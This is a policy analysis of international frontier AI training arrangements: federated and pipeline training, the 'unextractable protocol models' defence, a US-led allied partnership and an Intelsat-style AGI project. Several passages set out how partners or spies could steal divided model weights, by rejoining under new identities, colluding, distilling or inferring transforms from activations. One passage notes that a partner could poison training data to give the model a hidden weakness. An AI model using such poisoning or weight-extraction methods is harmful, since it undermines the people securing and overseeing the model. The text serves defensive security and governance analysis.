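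The Alliance reported its first results on 1 September 2026, from two experiments at four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The sites exchanged weights but not training data. When a connection failed, each site continued training from the latest update it had. The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. It therefore learned little from the Australian site, which is a problem for the consortium because its members will always have unequal machines.

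The Alliance also published a disappointing result about the national versions. Further training on culturally relevant text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. This problem matters as much as training speed because a national version is one of the main reasons for a government to join.

The Alliance planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. It does not expect to attempt a frontier-scale model before summer 2027, and then only if it has enough compute, data and money.

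### Full copies or separate layers

Tapestry uses federated training. Each site starts with a full copy of the model, trains it on local data for a while, and then sends its changed weights to be averaged with those from the other sites.

Chips in a single data centre normally combine their results after every training step, which would be far too slow over the internet. A model with 9 billion weights, the size of EuroLLM-9B, takes up about 18 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes almost two and a half minutes. If each training step takes five seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, their chips are idle 97 percent of the time. Exchanging weights every 500 steps reduces the idle time to about 5 percent, but the sites' copies of the model become more different between exchanges. In Tapestry's tests, halving the number of merges made the result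 about a third worse, even though the total amount of training was the same.

Federated training keeps data private, but every site has a full copy of the weights to guard. This matters less for Tapestry than for a secret project, because the Alliance wants the base model to be open. But if the finished model turned out to be dangerous and the partners decided not to publish it, copies would already exist in several countries.

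Pipeline training divides the model itself. A language model processes text through a long series of layers, and each site holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first site runs its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second site, which runs its own layers and passes the results on. During training, corrections travel in the opposite direction.

In pipeline training, each site holds one stage, a group of the model's layers, so no site needs enough hardware for the whole model. The sites have to communicate at every step, so training over the internet depends on compressing what they send. Dividing the layers does not by itself keep the model secret. If the project assigns layers at random, an attacker can copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name to receive a different stage, and repeat this until it has them all.

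### Making stolen pieces incompatible

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against this attack. The partners keep changing the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages in ways that cancel out. The complete model works as before, but a stage copied today will not fit one copied last week.

The principle works with small matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose one partner holds matrix A and the next holds matrix B. The model multiplies its input by A and then by B, so A and B affect the answer only through their product.

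```
A = | 1  1 |      B = | 2  0 |      A × B = | 3  3 |
    | 0  1 |          | 1  3 |              | 1  3 |
```

The partners now choose a matrix T and its inverse. Multiplying by T and then by its inverse changes nothing, just like multiplying by 5 and then by 1/5.

```
T = |  0  1 |      inverse of T = | 0  -1 |
    | -1  0 |                     | 1   0 |
```

The first partner replaces A with A × T, and the second replaces B with T⁻¹ × B. Both matrices change, but their product stays the same.

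```
new A = | -1  1 |      new B = | -1  -3 |      new A × new B = | 3  3 |
        | -1  0 |              |  2   0 |                      | 1  3 |
```

A thief who copied the old A and later copies the new B gets the wrong product:

```
old A × new B = | 1  -3 |
                | 2   0 |
```

For an input of (1, 1), the real model returns (4, 6) and the thief's version returns (3, −3).

In the full method, the partners on each side of a boundary repeat the following steps, for example every 30 seconds:

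1. One partner generates a random T and its inverse and sends them to its neighbour.
2. Each partner multiplies its half of the change into its own weights.
3. Both delete T, so that the change survives only inside the weights.

Later changes never undo earlier ones, so a thief would need the product of every T used in between to match two stages copied at different times. A newcomer must also wait for two changes before receiving any layers, which prevents an attacker from switching stages quickly enough to learn each T.

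Besides multiplying matrices, many real models rescale the numbers between layers, so Long and colleagues add an extra matrix at that point to make the changes cancel. Modern language models also have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. These strengthen the defence because they make each stage depend on the changes at both of its boundaries. A thief then needs every stage of the model within three consecutive changes.

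### A few large partners

The defence works best when each attacker controls a tiny share of the machines. Suppose a model has ten stages, ten machines hold each stage, and an attacker controls one machine in a thousand. Over a million rounds of random assignment, the attacker is almost certain to collect all ten stages without the changing matrices, but with them the chance is below one in a billion, according to the paper's formula.

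If ten states each controlled a tenth of the machines, the same formula would give each state about a 65 percent chance of receiving all ten stages within any three consecutive changes. Every state would soon have the whole model, so the partners would need to assign fixed layers to each state instead. Because the partners would know one another's identities, none could rejoin under a false name, but they could still collude.

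Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest. If each of ten states holds one stage of the model, all ten can assemble it immediately by combining their layers. Nine might also be able to rebuild it by training replacements for the missing layers, at a fraction of the original cost. A two-state project has much weaker protection. Each state can save its own layers after every change, so any layers it steals from the other will fit one of its saved copies.

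An outside intelligence service could get the same result by breaking into every site and copying the layers at the same moment. Dividing the model means the service has to enter more sites, but it does not make any site more secure.

### Experiments with small models

Long and colleagues tested whether the changes damaged a model, what they cost, and whether a thief could repair mismatched pieces.

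| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Running models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights after 10,000 changes | Almost no loss of accuracy |
| Extra cost of running a 1-billion-weight model | 3% more time, 0.1% more network traffic, 10% more chip memory |
| Training three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens | Final error within 0.01 of ordinary training |
| Extra cost of training | 1.6% more time, less than 1% more memory |
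| Repairing a model assembled from mismatched stages | At least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch to the same standard |

Accuracy depends on keeping a high-precision copy of the weights. Without one, rounding errors accumulated in the low-precision formats that companies often use to run models, and eventually made the models useless. The training method also has to work with the changes to the weights. Adam, a very common method, stores squared values, which have lost their plus and minus signs, so it cannot adjust them when the weights change. Long and colleagues used Muon instead.

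All of these tests simulated the partners on one machine, so they show that the mathematics works at small scale but provide little evidence about how it would perform on real networks or against real spies. Long and colleagues did not test attacks that extract secrets from timing or other side effects of computation.

The 60 percent figure is more encouraging against a hobbyist than against a government. At that rate, a thief who stole mismatched pieces of a model that cost $200 million to train would still save $80 million. The figure also falls short of the earlier definition in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which called a model unextractable only if getting a usable copy would take more compute than training one from scratch.

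A permanent partner might find an easier attack. If it sends the same text through the model on two dates and records the activations at the boundary of its part of the model, it may be able to calculate the combined change between those dates. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. However, partners in a joint project would probably have the right to use the finished model, and could repeat a long question whenever they liked.

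The partners could also distill the model by training another model on its answers. The changing matrices would not prevent this because they leave every answer the same, and Long and colleagues treat this kind of copying as a separate problem. The partner with the last stage would be especially well placed to do it, since it could record all the answers that pass through its machines. Limits on the number of questions would have to cover the partners as well as outside customers.

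### The distance from frontier training

Covenant-72B, one of the largest models trained over the internet, appeared in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. This is twice as many as EuroLLM-9B's training took, but only about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the abandoned American control on weights.

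Tests of unextractable models are much further behind in scale. The largest GPT-2 model in the experiments took roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, about one six-millionth of 10²⁶.

Frontier models are also growing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A model with 5 trillion weights would take up about 10 terabytes, and sending one copy over a 1-gigabit connection would take almost a day. Federated training at that size would require much faster links between countries and enough hardware at each site for the whole model. Pipeline training avoids that hardware requirement, but running a divided model can be slow. Long and colleagues cite Petals, an earlier system that reached about six tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model.

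Joint training over the internet can already produce useful mid-sized models, but nobody has shown that it can produce a frontier model. Sites with fast private links and thousands of chips each would do better than volunteers, which is one reason for governments to take part.

### Who could stop a divided model

How easily the partners could shut down a divided model depends on how many of them hold each stage. If each stage is in only one country, any country can stop the model by disconnecting its machines. Each partner then has the kind of kill switch that Europeans fear Washington might use. A partner could use it to stop a dangerous model, but could also threaten to stop a harmless one in an unrelated trade dispute.

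Backup copies reduce each state's power to stop the model by disconnecting. Suppose ten states hold ten stages, with each stage in two states. The model then stops only if both holders of some stage disconnect. But each state now holds two stages, so as few as five states might be able to assemble the whole model, which makes theft easier.

Refusing an individual user is simpler. The site running the model's first stage receives the question and the site running the last stage produces the answer, so either could run a filter or block an account. The other partners see only lists of numbers and would have to trust those two sites. They could require both sites to keep records and let an independent body check those records, though this would expose more of the users' private questions.

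Dividing a model helps prevent misuse, because a partner with only a few layers can't remove the safeguards and use the model in secret. That partner could still change the model for everyone by altering its own layers, and the others might struggle to find the cause because they can't inspect those layers.

Regulators would have the same difficulty. They could test the model by asking it questions, but would need every partner's help to examine the weights. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and keep transparent records for outside checks. This is sensible, but it depends on partners agreeing about what counts as harmful and acting when they find it.

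A treaty or contract could at least make one organisation legally responsible. That organisation could answer regulators, report incidents and order the partners to disconnect. Tapestry has the beginnings of such a body. According to the AI Alliance, a board of major contributors will govern Tapestry and a non-profit will host its models. But the board could not delete the copies that partners already have.

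Keeping data at home also limits what partners disclose to one another. Tapestry asks contributors to describe where their data came from, its licence and whether it contains private information, but other partners do not receive the sensitive data. Although Tapestry is open about its failures, partners cannot fully check one another's work. One partner could train on text designed to give the model a hidden weakness, and the others would have to find it by testing the merged model.

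### Publishing the weights instead

Partners could avoid the question of who holds the model by publishing it. Anyone could then test its abilities, study its weights and adapt it without permission. Publication does not disclose everything, since developers often keep their training data private (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

Many governments already build on models that others have published. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports on an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose their approach, 19 build on open weights, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both.

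The main attraction of a published model is that nobody can withdraw it. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai responded to the June order on Anthropic's models by releasing GLM-5.2 the next day and advertising its borderless access. Organisations can also keep their records private by running a model on their own machines. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* cites an American judge's order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers.

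However, the same permanence makes mistakes much worse. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities. If they wrongly judge a model safe to publish, people anywhere can adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design.

Open weights do not end dependence either. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give away the weights and profit from the products and services around them, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. Users can keep running an old model indefinitely, but they still depend on someone else to publish the next one.

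China may soon publish fewer model weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some advanced models. The thresholds include 2 trillion weights, 10²⁶ training operations and a place among the world's ten best models. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models.

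The Straits Times reports that the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. A requirement that companies register covered exports in advance took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this requirement as a way for Beijing to collect information before deciding what to license. The controls could also complicate joint training, because a Chinese partner in a federated project might be making an export each time it sent the weights of a covered model abroad.

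The best argument for publication still holds, which is that users can keep a model they have downloaded. A hospital in Vietnam that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in one evening. Most models pose no unusual danger, and for them secure access is probably worth more than the ability to recall the model. Anthropic itself opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The ability to recall matters more for a model that could help an amateur carry out a major attack, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies already in use.

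Several proposals would therefore make publication depend on testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing a model's degree of openness on how safe it has proved to be. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests that American developers publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, the developers would gain protection from competition law when they cooperate on security.

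Partners in a federated project would find it hard to keep a promise to withhold a model until it has been tested, because any one of them could publish its copy early. If each partner held only some of the model's layers, the partners could keep the layers apart while outside testers prompted the model, and combine and publish them only if the results were acceptable. Testers could not examine the weights during this period, but no single partner could release the full weights before the others agreed.

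## A US-led allied partnership to train frontier models

A US-led partnership would train the model at one heavily guarded American site and then decide how to share it. The alternative of splitting a model between countries can keep any one partner from holding a usable copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a plan for a US-led partnership. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote it in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025.

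### Members, money and the first training run

The members would be the United States and allied democracies, such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies would join too. Belfield names the chip companies Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, along with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main reason to pool money is the expected cost. Belfield projects that by 2030 a single training run could take 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times the threshold in the abandoned US control on model weights. At the speed assumed earlier for JUPITER, a 1-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips would need more than three years to complete that run. Belfield expects such a run to require tens of millions of H100 equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments would probably borrow their share, and companies and large investors would add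 theirs.

This projection extends past trends, and Belfield accepts that the case is weaker if larger training runs stop producing better models or if training across many sites becomes practical. Developers have also continued to find private money. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly held talks about a $30 billion funding round. Cost is therefore a stronger reason for allied governments to join than for the leading companies.

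The partnership would begin with a pilot. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the members would commit to buying the next generation. They would build a shared cluster with those chips and train a frontier model on it, testing the model before, during and after training. If the pilot succeeded, they would repeat the process with newer chips every year or two. The European physics laboratory CERN grew similarly, by building increasingly large particle accelerators, and its members could decide on each one separately.

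Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and to notify or consult its allies. Requiring unanimity could cause deadlock, and voting could leave the US outvoted. Allies would have to negotiate their terms before joining, and could threaten to leave if they later became unhappy.

The cluster would have to withstand spying by other states, which means SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. American security agencies would run its physical, cyber and personnel security. Staff might work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and need permission to attend foreign conferences. Many secure government sites employ only citizens, but that rule would exclude the British and Canadian researchers Belfield wants on the project. The partnership would need a way to clear allied staff, perhaps based on existing intelligence-sharing agreements.

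### The three institutions around it

Belfield proposes the partnership alongside three other institutions. Two of them are modelled on the nuclear regime, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept its safeguards.

| Institution | Main task | What it would do for the partnership |
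|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Make developers report large training runs, secure their weights and share test results | Stop companies outside the partnership from training equally powerful models under weaker rules |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, inspect data centres and promote shared benefits | Oversee the cluster, transfers of weights and the bodies that receive them |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Limit large exports of the best chips to states that meet the agency's standards | Give states a reason to comply, and possibly serve as a condition of membership |

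The pilot could start without any of these, since it needs only money, chips and a secure site. Sending weights to other countries would be much harder to justify without inspectors. Nuclear history suggests inspectors could take a long time to arrive. According to Belfield, the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded. The partnership could train several generations of models in that time.

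Governments have made little progress towards creating the agency. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 twenty nations, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, but the United States abstained. Without American support, such an agency could not inspect the partnership's own cluster.

American chip policy has also moved away from the proposed agreement. Belfield expected the UAE to resent losing access to chips for lack of effective AI regulation. But in July the US let the Emirati government and G42 import chips without a licence, and published no conditions on frontier model regulation.

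### Checking the fighter-jet comparison

People often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts behind the phrase. Belfield thinks CERN shows the value of sharing expensive equipment, but is a poor model for a technology with large military uses. The same applies to the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, both of which include geopolitical rivals.

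Belfield prefers to compare the partnership to the American F-35 fighter jet programme. Allies joined in three tiers, according to how much they paid, and their tier affected their access to technology and their place in the queue for aircraft. Belfield also mentions the CFM56 aircraft engine, which French and American companies build together, and Britain's use of American Trident missiles.

The F-35 only partly supports the comparison. Belfield gives its initial research and development cost as $400 billion, but that is roughly what the Pentagon once expected to pay for developing the jet and buying the whole American fleet, with development accounting for less than a quarter of the total. The eight foreign partners promised about $4.5 billion towards development, less than a tenth of what it eventually cost. If an AI partnership followed this pattern, the United States would pay for nearly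 all of the first cluster.

The programme also suggests that partners can expect only limited influence. In 2006 Britain, the largest foreign contributor, threatened to pull out unless it received the technology to operate its jets independently, and the United States agreed to terms. But it later refused to give any partner the aircraft's full source code. In 2019 it expelled Turkey, which had helped pay for the jet and made parts for it, for buying a Russian air-defence system. A partner in the AI project could lose its place in a similar dispute.

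### Central access or licensed copies

Belfield describes two ways to give members access to the finished model. Under central access, users in every member country would send questions to the partnership's own machines. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model for local needs and sell access to it.

| | Central access | Licensed national bodies |
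|---|---|---|
| Who sees dangerous abilities first | The partnership's testers | The same testers for the original model, but each licensed body for its adapted version |
| Sites to defend | One, if all the machines are together | The original site and at least one for each licensed body |
| Who answers for misuse | The partnership | Probably the licensed body, under its own country's law |
| What happens if Washington cuts off an ally | The ally loses the model | The ally can keep running its copy |

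Belfield does not settle who would be legally liable, so the third row assumes that responsibility follows control of the service.

Under central access, allied governments would learn of a dangerous ability early only if their own testers worked at the site or had a right to the results. Belfield argues that a joint project would have to share some facts internally, such as when a training run starts and how much compute it uses. But even with a duty to consult allies, American agencies could see alarming results weeks before allied governments did. The White House asked for a similar head start over AISI in September. The founding agreement could prevent this delay by giving named allied testers the results the same day American agencies receive them.

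With licensed copies, the partnership might never learn about abilities that appear after a national body adapts the model. If a licensed company trained the model on security reports and found that it had become much better at breaking into networks, the company would have a commercial reason not to disclose this. Belfield wants monitors to prevent copying and any fine-tuning that creates dangerous abilities, which would probably require testing every important new version.

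Central access also makes misuse easier to trace. If someone in France used the model to attack a Canadian hospital, one organisation would hold the records and could close the account. With licensed copies, investigators might need help from several companies and governments. However, central records would let the project's American operators see what allied ministries ask the model, so a ministry that handles secret material may reasonably insist on a local copy.

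Belfield compares licensing copies of a model to supplying nuclear power stations with low-enriched uranium from an enrichment plant under inspection. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring it, but they cannot detect a copied model this way. AI inspectors would therefore have to check every way data could leave a building, including through staff.

### How much risk the copies add

The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold the weights. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of having the weights stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance that ten sites all get through the year without a theft is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of at least one theft.

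| Sites with the weights | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real yearly risk. They are also for ten sites, whereas a partnership with ten licensed bodies would have eleven, including the original cluster. To bring the total risk for ten sites back to 2 percent, each site would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.2 percent.

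In practice, the risks at different sites are correlated. The sites might all use the same chips and security software, so one hidden flaw could expose every copy. A rival state might also try much harder to steal the model during a crisis, which would raise the risk everywhere at once. If each site's average risk stays at 2 percent, correlation makes the chance of at least one theft lower than 18 percent, because the thefts tend to happen in the same years. For example, if half of each site's risk comes from a flaw they all share, the chance is about 10 percent. If every attack worked either everywhere or nowhere, it would be 2 percent.

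But the sites would not be equally secure, and a thief can choose the weakest. If nine sites each had a 2 percent risk of theft and a tenth had a 15 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft would be about 29 percent, assuming the risks were independent. In 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data, including information about the F-35 jet, from a small Australian subcontractor. The data was not classified, but the theft shows how a large programme can lose secrets through a minor partner. An AI partnership should therefore set a minimum level of security for every licensed body and refuse to send weights to those that fall short.

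### What governments and companies did in 2026

The closest existing project is a scientific partnership between the United States and Japan. In June, Japan became the first foreign member of the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that uses AI and supercomputers for research. Each country committed $500 million, according to *DOE, Japan Launch $1B Partnership Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). Eleven joint teams can use US Department of Energy supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku to study subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials.

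The US-Japan partnership shares costs and computers much as Belfield suggests, but on a far smaller scale and without a joint frontier model. Its $1 billion total also counts the value of data, facilities and expertise. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reports that the two governments were still discussing how to handle and share important data. The programme's head expected to add other strong American allies later in the year.

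AI companies have joined Genesis as suppliers. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into its consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). This shows they will work with a government project, but giving researchers credits is much easier than giving up their own frontier training.

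Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, has a wider membership. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* (2025) reports that its founding statement in December 2025 covered frontier models and mentioned joint ventures and shared investment. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. It proposes five working groups, including one on security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). None of them is assigned to train a model.

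The signatories also differ from Belfield's proposed members. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed, but so did India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. Canada, Taiwan and France were not among the first ten. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) says Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later. A group that includes Gulf states may suit chip supply and investment, but Belfield's argument that a partnership of democracies would be more legitimate would not apply to it.

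In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a further initiative to give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). It could help scientists who cannot afford large computers. Like the other efforts, it falls short of a shared frontier laboratory.

### Whether allies could rely on Washington

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave allies good reason to doubt an American promise of access. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) calls the cutoff "mere collateral damage" of domestic American policy and concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. French President Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

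Washington's later offer did not remove the problem. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the G7's "trusted partners" could be countries or companies. A company's access would not give its government a say over the rules. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios.

Supporters of a partnership can reply that allies would negotiate from a stronger position as members than as customers. ASML makes essential chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, TSMC makes the most advanced chips in Taiwan, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other parts of the chip supply chain. If Washington excluded these countries, they could in theory start their own project. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argues that the EU should lead a group of such countries and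 share development costs with them. Belfield considers an allied project without the United States a distant second choice, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

The Manhattan Project suggests that allies would need more than a promise from the president. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised Britain that neither would use the bomb against others without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, so Belfield is not quite right that Britain and Canada had no part in the project's decisions. In 1946, Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation, and Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. An AI partnership should therefore guarantee allies' access in American law, so that officials cannot withdraw it by letter.

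A backup copy in one allied country could strengthen the guarantee. Several governments would guard it, and allies could use it only if Washington broke the agreement. In the earlier example, adding a second site raises the yearly risk of theft from 2 to 4 percent, while giving copies to ten licensed bodies raises it to about 20 percent. The host country might seize the backup, but allies would have an option between depending completely on Washington and keeping a copy in every country.

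### What companies would give up

A leading developer would have to share its methods and profits with competitors, and accept security rules that slow its research and drive some employees away. In a later stage of Belfield's plan, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and possibly to nobody else. Companies could still train smaller models, but could no longer compete independently at the frontier.

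Belfield thinks that companies would resist nationalisation in court and that buying them at market value would cost trillions of dollars. The partnership would therefore let them profit from the shared model. This might attract a company that has fallen behind, but one that expects to win by itself has less reason to agree. Control over chips could force that company to join, but the partnership would then be hard to call voluntary.

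The best argument for companies is security. No developer wants to impose intrusive vetting and isolated offices while its rivals move faster without them. A common rule removes that disadvantage, and government agencies can offer protection that no company can provide alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman also told G7 leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today. His remark supports governments making the rules, but it isn't an offer to let them run the training.

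### China's response

China would probably see the partnership as an attempt to keep it permanently behind. When the United States and its partners signed the November declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A frontier laboratory that excluded China and bought the best chips would challenge China much more seriously than that declaration.

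Belfield replies that a joint project would be less threatening than a secret American one. Several governments and companies would know about each training run, which would make a surprise attack harder to plan. The partnership could also show China edited test results, and might later accept inspections. Belfield expects the partnership's lead to give it time for careful safety work.

These measures would ease China's fear of a secret project, but not its fear of falling further behind. In the two-team race model, a larger lead allows more caution only if hostility grows more slowly than the lead. The lead may be smaller than Belfield assumes, because Chinese developers have rented advanced chips abroad and released strong models.

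The United States and China could lower the risk by agreeing on a warning system before the partnership trains its first model. They have discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in November that it was not yet working.

### One project instead of several

Belfield acknowledges that the plan would concentrate power by reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. A single project might follow a mistaken approach, respond slowly to new ideas or give its leaders too much control over a valuable technology. If it reached artificial general intelligence first, it might have no serious competitor.

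Belfield replies in part that rising costs are already concentrating frontier training in a few companies. Belfield also expects allied governments to question risky decisions, and wants oversight by Congress and the courts. But allies that Washington only has to consult cannot block its decisions, so their membership is a weak check on American power.

One of Belfield's ideas for controlling chips could give allied governments a stronger say over training. Engineers could design the chips to start a large training run only after every authorised party had approved it with a digital signature. Belfield suggests this mainly to make smuggled chips useless, but the partnership could also let allied governments sign. Any of them could then block a training run, though they could abuse this power just as partners in a divided model could. The signatures would not control how Washington used a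 trained model, so allies would also need a say over the machines that run it.

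## An international AGI project modelled on Intelsat

In a US-led partnership, allies could lose access to the model whenever the US government changed its mind. A more ambitious proposal is an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would give allies votes, a share of the profits and part of the key to the weights. Members could not train frontier models outside the project without its approval. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, through which the United States and its allies built a worldwide satellite network in the 1960s.

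Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, compared an international AGI project to Intelsat in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Ten months later, MacAskill published a detailed design with a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task humans can, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A system that matched the best engineers but cost more than they do would not qualify. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when the project had achieved AGI.

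### How Intelsat divided control

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

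| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the votes | 60.1% at first, with a floor of 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, shrinking every founder's share in proportion. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the American share of 60.1 percent would then fall to 49.9 percent, below the stated floor. A starting share of about 61 percent would fit better. Either way, the arrangement was clearly meant to ensure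 that no decision could pass against American opposition.

The allies had some power too. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

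Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. They could also expect contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies were competitive on price and quality.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited region by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, followed in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and its members privatised it in 2001.

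### What carries over to AI

Hadshar and MacAskill conclude from this history that governments can move quickly if they begin with a few allies, weight the votes so that the United States will accept the deal, and leave the hardest questions for a later agreement. Intelsat took only two years from the American law to the signing. The paper argues that Intelsat is a promising model if governments want a joint AGI project, but does not claim that such a project is a good idea.

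The third lesson is the hardest to apply to AGI. European governments accepted American control in 1964 because they expected the US lead to shrink, which would strengthen them in the next negotiation. The lead did shrink, and the American vote fell to 40 percent. MacAskill's draft treaty copies the arrangement, with a definitive agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might widen the American lead. A country with a decisive advantage would have little reason to give up votes, so allies should negotiate at the start for the terms they need.

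Military use also complicates the comparison, because governments could not separate military and civilian uses of AGI as easily as they did with satellites. Armed forces kept their classified communications on separate satellites, and American arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to learn from those systems. An AGI model that plans deliveries for a supermarket might also plan them for an army. Hadshar and MacAskill therefore suggest giving full technical access to a small group of founders and much less to everyone else.

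Allies would have more to offer than they did in 1964, when Europe considered threatening to build its own system but realised that it couldn't. Their place in the chip supply chain gives them a better chance of good terms, but it could slow negotiations because they can hold out for longer.

### Shares and votes

MacAskill presents his design as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Five of the nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its exclusion might make China more willing to join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

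| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not specified |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes.

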